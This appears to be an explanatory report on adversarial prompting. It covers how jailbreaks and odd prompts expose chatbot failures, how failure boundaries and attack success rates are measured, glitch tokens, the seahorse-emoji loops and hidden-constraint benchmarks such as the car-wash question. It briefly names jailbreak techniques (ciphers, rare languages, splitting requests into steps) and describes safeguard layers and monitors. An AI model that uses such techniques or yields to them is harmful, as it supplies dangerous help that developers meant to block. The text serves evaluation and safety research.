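# Can adversarial prompts find where large language models fail, and do larger models stop failing?

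## What is a failure boundary, and how can a prompt reveal it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine one or more of these models with an interface and other software. The text that a user types is the prompt. Adversarial prompting means writing prompts to make a chatbot fail, either by answering a harmless question wrongly or by giving help that its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers do this to find weaknesses before criminals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they match experts on difficult examinations but still fail at some basic tasks.

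The failure boundary separates the prompts that a chatbot handles acceptably from those on which it fails. It is less definite than it sounds because of how a chatbot produces its answers.

### How a chatbot answers

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, less likely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can get different answers on different runs, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

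In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

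A model's token probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a vast collection of text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then refine it with examples and feedback. The second stage includes safety training, in which developers show the model examples of refusals, reward answers that human raters prefer, and train it against attacks that have worked. Safety training changes the token probabilities and can make a refusal very likely after a dangerous request, but it does not install a rule that the program must obey.

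Developers therefore usually add several other safeguards, each of them imperfect. Some remove dangerous material from the text before training the model on it. Developers also add filters that check the finished model's prompts and answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its filters as separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous uses. Other monitors read the model's written reasoning before the answer goes out, and companies monitor accounts so they can cut off users who keep trying to get around the safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats it as an open question whether training methods alone can be made reliable.

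Because of these layers, a failure belongs to the whole system, not only to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The same prompt can get an answer from one configuration and be blocked by the other.

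### Odd prompts and jailbreaks

An odd prompt is a harmless but unusual question or string that makes a model err or produce nonsense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example adapted from real answers. A riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. A system without step-by-step reasoning answered "sugar cube", with the explanation that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system tried a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer.

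A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker usually starts with a plainly worded request that the model refuses, then changes the wording, language or framing until the model complies. Known methods include writing the request in a cipher, translating it into a language rare in the training data, and splitting it into steps that each look innocent. Many leading models now resist most of these older methods, though researchers keep finding new ones.

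Riddles and jailbreaks expose different weaknesses. The model failed to produce the right answer to the riddle, whereas after a successful jailbreak it produces an answer that its training should have held back. Riddles are also easier to mark because they have a solution to check against, while somebody has to decide whether the answer to a jailbreak was harmful.

### Where the idea of a nearby failure comes from

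The idea that a failing input can lie right beside a good one comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest pixel changes that would alter the label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, using changes that the eye can hardly see, and named the results adversarial examples. Random changes almost never have this effect. On one network that read handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 (where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the problem to the networks' largely linear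 response to their input and derived a fast way of producing such pictures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concluded more broadly that robustness is "orthogonal to performance", since a classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary pictures and drop to random guessing under attack. A decade of attempted defences has not solved the problem, and researchers were still trying to explain it in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

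### Elicitation probability, failure region and boundary

A classifier gives one label per picture, so it either fails on that picture or does not. A chatbot's answers vary, and the definition has to allow for that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probability. Fix a prompt x and a specified bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. Then

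p(x) = the probability that one sampled answer to x shows the behaviour.

To estimate it, a tester samples many answers to the same prompt and counts the bad ones. Now choose a threshold t, above 0 and at most 1. The failure region is the set of prompts that reach it,

F(t) = {x : p(x) ≥ t},

and the failure boundary is the edge of that set, where a small change to the prompt moves the model from acceptable to bad output.

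A single bad answer shows little more than that p(x) is above zero for that prompt. To locate the boundary, a tester needs to sample many answers to each of two prompts. Suppose the prompts differ by one word, and the bad behaviour appears in 70 of 100 answers to one and 5 of 100 answers to the other. For t = 0.5, the boundary very probably runs between them. If the counts were 52 and 47, the tester could not tell whether it does, because an estimate near one half from 100 samples is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

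A small change is harder to define for text than for images. Image researchers limit how much each pixel's value may change, often to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. A dangerous answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so an attacker may write anything. Each study has to choose its own convention for whether "nearby" means one changed character, one changed word or a paraphrase.

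Failure regions also differ in shape. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map them in three models with an automated search. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, failed almost everywhere on the map. GPT-OSS-20B failed in separate clusters, and the search could not push GPT-5-Mini's failure score above a certain level. The maps are rough, because they depend on a score the researchers devised and covered at most 63% of the behaviours laid out. They suggest that the shape of a failure region matters as well as the number of failing prompts, since scattered clusters are harder to hit than one broad region.

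### Why the boundary is blurred

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much chance affects models' answers near the boundary. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, repeating each request 20 times per model across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Labels were least consistent for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

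Whether a prompt lies in the failure region can depend on how failure is defined. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. If only full compliance counts as failure, the estimated elicitation probability is 8/20, or 0.4, and the prompt lies outside the failure region for t = 0.5. If partial answers also count, the estimate is 17/20, or 0.85, and the prompt lies well inside the region.

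The right threshold depends on how many tries matter. If a prompt has probability p of producing a bad answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one bad answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90. A high threshold identifies prompts that fail routinely but misses prompts like this one, which an attacker can send repeatedly. But if any probability above zero counted as failing, every prompt would fail, because an unfiltered model that samples from all its tokens gives every possible text some tiny probability after every prompt.

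In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older model. None succeeded on a single attempt. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder judge, which only checks that stock refusal phrases are absent, counted all 50 as successes. Some of those answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the worst of 100 gives any judge many chances to be wrong.

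The measured success rate can depend mostly on the choice of judge. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into rare languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase test and in 2.7% by the judge model. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. The judge model is not always the strictest, though. For a different attack, based on nested fiction, the success rate was 37.3% by the judge model and zero by a trained classifier.

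People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what he called a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help. There is no common standard for how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed a five-step scale for cybersecurity (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026). A failure region therefore always depends on the particular system, behaviour, threshold and judge.

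### Existence, frequency and cost

People arguing about whether a chatbot is safe often confuse three things. The first is existence, or whether the failure region contains any prompt at all. The second is frequency, the share of prompts from a stated source (the prompt distribution) that fall inside the region. The third is difficulty, measured by the attempts, time or money a given attacker needs to find a failing prompt.

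A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose there are a million possible prompts and two models. Model A fails on 1,000 of them, all strings that nobody would think of. Model B fails on 10, all among 200 simple rewordings of a forbidden request. To keep chance out of the example, assume that a failing prompt fails every time and that an attacker never repeats a prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
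| Does a failing prompt exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Share that fails if all prompts are equally likely | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Average tries, picking prompts at random | about 1,000 | about 91,000 |
| Average tries, starting with the 200 rewordings | about 1,200 | about 18 |

B fails a hundred times less often than A, but it is far easier to break for an attacker who starts with the obvious prompt. A tester who samples prompts at random would rank B as safer, which is wrong for that attacker. B's lower failure rate also depends on the assumption that all prompts are equally likely. If one in twenty messages from real users were one of the 200 rewordings, and the rest were spread evenly over the other prompts, B would fail about 2,500 times in a million messages and A about 950 times.

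Each quantity also requires different evidence. One verified failure proves that failures exist, and a mathematical theorem can too, but neither gives a rate. Estimating frequency requires a sample from the right distribution or a forecast based on elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues note that a search that optimises prompts can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others that exist. Cost depends on who is searching and with what tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, expresses it as the estimated dollar price of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

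Most jailbreak studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output within a stated budget. This rate rises with the budget even if the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts, and one attack went from leading another by 32 percentage points to trailing it by 50. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attacks under such different conditions to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that a rate has a clear meaning only if the study states the criterion of success, the distribution of requests and the conditions for the attacker, and that the judge must then measure the criterion well.

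Distinguishing these quantities lets us ask two precise questions about adversarial prompting. First, for a given chatbot, behaviour, threshold and judge, how reliably does a search with a given amount of effort find prompts in the failure region, and what can we conclude if it finds none? Second, as developers increase scale (model size, training data and computing power), clean the data, extend safety training and add safeguards, does the failure region become empty, or do its prompts only become rarer in ordinary use or harder to find?

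## Why do some harmless prompts make chatbots produce nonsense?

In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat certain odd strings, such as the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. In September 2025, several chatbots wrongly insisted that a seahorse emoji exists, then produced a series of fish, horse and unicorn emojis. These answers to harmless prompts looked more like malfunctions than ordinary mistakes. Researchers have since traced both failures to specific steps in how a model turns text into numbers and back into text.

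### Glitch tokens

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list before they train the model, using a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with units roughly the size of single characters and repeatedly merges a pair that often appears side by side in a sample of text into a new token. Any string that is common enough in the sample becomes a token of its own, however odd it is. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts these numbers until they capture some of the token's meaning.

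Some harmless prompts produce nonsense because they contain what researchers call glitch tokens, which are strings that are in the model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training text. This can happen when the vocabulary is built from a different sample of text, in which those strings are common. A glitch token's embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, so the model receives numbers that carry no information about the string. The model also becomes unable to write the token, because training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right continuation.

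Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such prompts by accident. They were grouping similar tokens by their embeddings in OpenAI's GPT models, and the same few strange strings kept turning up near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model responded to other strings with evasions, insults and remarks such as "You are a banana." Several of the strings are usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text and then trained the models on more carefully selected text.

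They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary at temperature 0, which left a few thousand suspect tokens. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and narrowed them down to 374. About 133 were "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed instead of repeating, so that "bsite" became "website". By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the strange behaviour, though the GPT-3 model still did.

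### Finding glitch tokens automatically

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, replaced most of this prompting with an inspection of the model's own numbers. Their method works on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It first sets aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, then ranks the rest by how untrained they look. Many models store one embedding for reading a token and another for writing it. For these models, a reading embedding close to zero is the warning sign. If a model uses the same embedding for both purposes, Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference u, and compute for every token i

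distance(i) = 1 − (E_i · u) / (|E_i| |u|),

where E_i is the token's embedding. A distance near zero means that the embedding points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt, even though the same prompts make ordinary tokens very likely. To see how many failures this shortlist misses, they also ran the same test on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, an open model. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, and 175 of them, about nine tenths, were on the 2% shortlist.

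Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens in all 24 models for which they report results, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The numbers support the explanation Rumbelow and Watkins suggested. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B, which were trained on the same text as their tokenizer, had 10 and 14 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo, which used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. A single document can also cause the problem. Several long glitch tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, come from one file that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in Java.

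Making the model bigger does not reliably help. Llama 3 had 556 confirmed tokens at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 462 at 70 billion, but Llama 2 had 20 at 7 billion and 32 at 70 billion. In the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, GPT-2 XL lost less accuracy on the strange strings than the much bigger GPT-J.

A new tokenizer removes old glitch tokens but can introduce others. Some strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer for GPT-4o, and Land and Bartolo found new glitch tokens in it, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* relays similar findings for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models mistook the string " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression.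 All these models date from early 2025 or before. Whether a newer chatbot has glitch tokens depends on its own vocabulary and training text, so its developer has to check again.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji its own number, has a dolphin, an octopus and several fish, but it has never had a seahorse emoji. Many people remember one. On 6 September 2025, a user on the social network X posted an answer in which ChatGPT failed to recognise that the emoji does not exist, and others began asking different chatbots about it.

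The AI researcher Theia Vogel explained the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) with a technique called the logit lens. A model computes each token in a series of steps called layers. The logit lens converts the unfinished result after each layer into tokens, as if the calculation had ended there, which gives a series of rough drafts of the next token.

The failure begins when a chatbot says that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), offers two possible reasons for this mistake. The training text contains many people who are sure that the emoji exists, and a model could also infer it from the other sea animals that have one. Once the answer says that the emoji exists, the natural next thing to write is the emoji itself. Vogel found that the model's internal state in the late layers then combines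 "seahorse" with "emoji", as Spicker (2026) explains in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. This kind of combination works for emojis that exist. The output step compares this state with every token in the vocabulary and gives the best matches the highest scores. Because there is no seahorse emoji to match, the model produces a fish or a horse instead.

The wrong emoji is now part of the text the model has to continue. When a sentence introduces a seahorse emoji but shows a horse, a correction is likely to follow, so the model writes something like "no, wait" and tries again. Its internal state is much the same as before, and the output step again produces the wrong animal.

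Training on more facts can prevent this failure, because the opening "yes" is a factual error. A model that has learned that there is no seahorse emoji answers "no" and never reaches the output step that fails. Spicker is right that the output step fails, but wrong to argue that the model's knowledge is correct and that more facts therefore cannot help.

Some chatbots answered correctly from the start. The table combines press tests from Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* with transcripts from SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a small hobby project.

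| Chatbot or model | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Looped, in some cases through dozens of emoji | Tangermann, heise |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Looped, then still maintained that the emoji exists | Tangermann |
| gpt-oss-20b | Offered the dolphin over and over until the transcript ended | SeahorseBench |
| Kimi K2 | Made four wrong attempts, then said there is no such emoji | SeahorseBench |
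| Qwen2.5 7B | Said yes, showed a wrong emoji and stopped | SeahorseBench |
| Google's AI Mode | Correct | Tangermann |
| Gemini, Meta AI | Correct | heise |

The failure persisted in models newer than the ones that made it famous. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an undated poll of eight OpenAI models, found that six answered that the emoji exists. Of those six, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also gave a Unicode number for it, and GPT-5.2 went into a loop. Only GPT-5.4 and o3 answered correctly, and o3 is older than GPT-5, so newer models were not always better. The poll records only one answer per model, which is too few to estimate an elicitation probability, and it does not cover the models of late 2026.

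The seahorse emoji question is also a poor test because it is well known. Gemini and Meta AI referred to Vogel's post in their answers to heise, so they may have been right because people had already written about the failure. A model can learn that there is no seahorse emoji and still give a wrong answer about an emoji that nobody has discussed.

### Answers that repeat or go wrong midway

The gpt-oss-20b transcript shows how a loop can become endless. Each repetition is added to the text the model is continuing, and after many repetitions the model is likely to produce another. Land and Bartolo found that glitch tokens also sometimes made OpenAI's older models degenerate into repetition.

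An answer can also start well and turn false or harmful partway through without any strange string in the prompt. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo propose a mathematical explanation in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026). They start from the attention head, the component that determines how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the next one. A large model has many of these heads in many layers, but Johnson and Huo replace them all with one "effective" head. They then sort the possible continuations into competing groups, some good and some bad. In this simplified model, the output at each step comes from the group that best matches the text so far.

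A toy calculation shows how a good answer can turn bad under these assumptions. Let A be the prompt's total pull towards good continuations over bad ones. Suppose that the embeddings of the good tokens happen to match the bad group slightly better than they match their own. Every good token that the model writes then adds a small pull b towards the bad group. After n tokens the balance is

A − bn,

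and the answer turns bad once n is greater than A/b. With A = 12 and b = 0.5, that happens after 24 good tokens. If b is zero or negative, it never happens. The turning point depends only on the prompt and the trained embeddings, which fits Johnson's remark to the physics organisation FirstPrinciples that it "is determined from the very start".

Johnson and Huo tracked the internal states of open-weight models and found that the many layers of real models amplify the effect instead of cancelling it. The gaps between the competing groups grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last. On six separately trained models, their formula correctly predicted the type of behaviour in 94% of cases, with no parameters fitted to the data.

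The 94% leaves out cases that Johnson and Huo classed as ambiguous, and a type of behaviour is much less specific than a particular wrong answer. Someone also has to decide beforehand which continuations are good and which are bad, so the formula cannot reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Johnson and Huo call the picture "extremely simplified" and compare it to using a paper plane to explain aviation. Their companion paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), attributes such shifts to interactions among all the tokens as they pass through the layers, so one head is not their whole explanation. They also find that the shifts occur at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot be the only cause.

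### From one failure to a list

Testers can search for failures more effectively when more is known about the cause. Glitch tokens are the easiest to search for because the vocabulary is finite and testers can use the embeddings to decide which tokens to check first. No comparable list of prompts exists for answers that go wrong midway, so people find them by chance or by running large numbers of prompts and looking for bad answers.

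The seahorse emoji lies in between. Unicode publishes every emoji, so a tester can list plausible ones that are missing and ask a model about each. Most may cause no trouble, since the loop starts only if the model first answers yes, but the list narrows the search. *PhantomBench* (2026) applies the same idea to concepts in general, testing models on ones that do not exist. Any answer that describes one as real is wrong, so testers don't need to look up the right answer. Models responded to these concepts much as they do to real but rare ones, which suggests that sparse training data is part of the problem here too.

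*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with programming requests for things that cannot exist and measured how often they made something up. For requests that theory rules out, the rate fell from 84% among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% among those with 80 billion or more. For requests involving something that merely sounded real, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest models did worst on invented names of code packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust, where they fabricated an answer to 85% of the prompts.

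## Can one measure the point at which a model starts to get a question wrong?

A list of failing prompts does not show how close an ordinary prompt is to failing. To measure that, a tester needs a question with a quantity, such as a distance, that can be changed step by step until the answer changes. In February 2026 a question of this kind spread across social media. A Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, then added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Heejin Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk. They should have told him to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

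This prompt contains a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that decides the answer. Here the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance suggests walking, and would be a good reason to walk on most other errands.

### Ten runs of the same question

Four answers are too few to tell a consistent pattern from chance. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question on behalf of Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one gateway. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose "drive" every time, 15 did so on some runs, and 33 never did.

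The repeats overturned some of the first results. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run and wrong on all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Even ten runs can mislead by chance, because a model that wrongly answers "walk" a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of giving ten right answers in a row.

Opper also had the data company Rapidata give the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". Seven models did better. The comparison is loose, because the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly on one try, while each model's figure is the share of its ten answers that were correct. Opper is also a vendor reporting its own test, and Wunderlich uses the result to promote the company's tools for adding context to prompts.

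Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to needing the car. On the single run, Sonar and Sonar Pro chose "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 m. A test that counts only right answers gives these answers full credit.

### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for the distance at which the answer changes. They used seven open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can read its token probabilities directly and does not have to sample answers. After each prompt they added the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. From these they computed a decision score,

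s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model is more likely to answer "walk" than "drive", and a negative score means the opposite. Ignoring all other answers, the probability of "walk" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 2.2 gives 90%, a score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −2.2 gives 10%. Since "walk" is the bad answer, this probability is the prompt's elicitation probability. For a threshold of t = 0.5, the failure boundary is where s crosses zero.

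With the car wash 100 m away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ran from +2.2 to +13.8, and a score of +13.8 means odds of about a million to one in favour of walking, the wrong answer. The researchers then tried 14 distances between 10 m and 100 km. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far.

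| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | Coffee: favours driving from | Car wash: favours driving from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never, up to 100 km | 3 km |
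| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The six failing models first favour driving at tested distances ranging from 200 m to 3 km. Each model's boundary is a little closer than the tested distance. Qwen3-8B, for instance, favours walking at 100 m and driving at 200 m, so its boundary is somewhere between the two.

The main purpose of the sweep was to find out how the hidden constraint enters the decision. If the constraint settled the matter, the score for the car wash would stay below zero and the curve would be flat, since no distance makes it sensible to leave the car at home. If the constraint were only one influence among several, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve and lie lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

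s_carwash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

Li and colleagues found the second pattern in all seven models. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average shift was between −2.0 and −10.1. For example, Qwen3-32B recommends walking to a coffee shop at any tested distance below 5 km and to a car wash at any tested distance below 2 km. Needing the car only reduces the distance at which the model recommends walking, although walking to a car wash is wrong at any distance because the car has to be there.

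GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance, but its curve also falls as the distance grows. It has only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 m away, so a shift of ordinary size takes its score below zero. On this reading, the model is right about the car wash mainly because its preference for walking is weak to begin with. Its margin is also thin, since a score of −2.1 on the 10 m car wash prompt still leaves about an 11% chance of "walk". That prompt is therefore outside the failure region for t = 0.5 but inside it for t = 0.1.

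The crossing points are stronger evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some extent. The shift is also not constant in every model; for Qwen3-8B it is −8.8 at 10 m and −4.9 on average. If the constraint determined the decision, the car wash curve would never cross zero, but it does in six models. The result for GPT-OSS-20B needs more caution because the model favours walking 100 km for a coffee. Something besides distance is probably affecting its answer, perhaps a general bias towards the word "walk" in this format.

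The distance at which a model switches to driving also depends on the errand. When the task was to fill the tank at a petrol station, Qwen3-4B switched at 3 km instead of 1 km, and Qwen3.5-27B at 500 m instead of 1 km. A third errand, replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, gave similar curves but is a poor test, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea and serves elsewhere in the same study as an example of a plan that cannot work.

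Some other questions had no boundary within the tested range. Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that does not offer the service the customer needs, and how far someone has to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the constraint, but the constraint shifted them so far that most of the models chose correctly at every value.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

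To see how common such errors are, the same researchers wrote a 500-prompt test called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) and ran it on 14 models, including closed ones. At its core are 142 everyday questions in which an obvious cue, such as a low price or a short distance, points to the wrong answer. The hidden constraints fall into five groups:

- something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash (presence)
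- the chosen means cannot do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot (capability)
- a precondition fails (validity)
- the business does not offer the service (scope)
- a necessary step or time window is missing, for example because the shop is closed (procedure)

The models answered 84.2% of these questions correctly on average. They did worst on presence questions, getting 61.5% right, compared with 82 to 93% for the other groups. Cue strength again affected accuracy, which rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one on 19 scenarios that came in three versions. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that passed the car wash sweep, had the lowest overall score of the 14 and got 31.7% of the presence questions right. It had also answered "walk" in nine of Wunderlich's ten runs. Passing one version of the question was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle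 others.

High accuracy on such questions can also mislead. A model may say "drive" because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. A tester can distinguish the two by removing the constraint, for example by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. The answer then changes to "walk" if the model was using the constraint, and stays "drive" if it was defaulting to the safe answer.

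Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs of questions, on this principle. The two versions of a question differ by a minimal edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem that a couch is too heavy to carry. A pair entered the set only if the edit reversed the right answer and at least four of five human raters agreed on the right answer to each version. Ten models then answered every prompt seven times.

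Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint is active, and pR the same probability when the constraint has been removed. The model's selectivity is

S = pA − pR.

S is 1 for a perfectly selective model (pA = 1, pR = 0) and 0 for a model that always chooses the cautious option (pA = 1, pR = 1), even though the always-cautious model passes every trick question. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every answer when the constraint was active and in 18% of answers when it was not, so its S is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

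| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(Differences of 0.01 come from rounding.)

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the trick questions alone but fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the pairs.

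The original failure persisted. When the constraint was active, GPT-5.4 was always right in four of the five groups of questions, but only 47% of the time on presence questions. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models gave the correct answer, "drive", 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on presence questions with an active constraint, though there were only 16 of these.

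Prompts that seem to fix the problem can also look less effective when tested on the matched pairs. Li and colleagues told models to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering. On HOB, the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, the same instruction left pA almost unchanged and raised pR by 0.05, so the model became slightly less selective. The two tests differ in format and scoring, and the researchers could not say which difference explains the conflicting results. Another instruction, to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to answer as if the constraint always applied. Its pA hardly changed, so a test made only of trick questions would not have revealed the problem.

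An automated judge can make the same mistake as the models. When GPT-5.4 graded with a note describing the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to versions of the questions without that constraint as wrong. Without the note, its verdicts matched the actual choices in all 480 answers.

### Does the model lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

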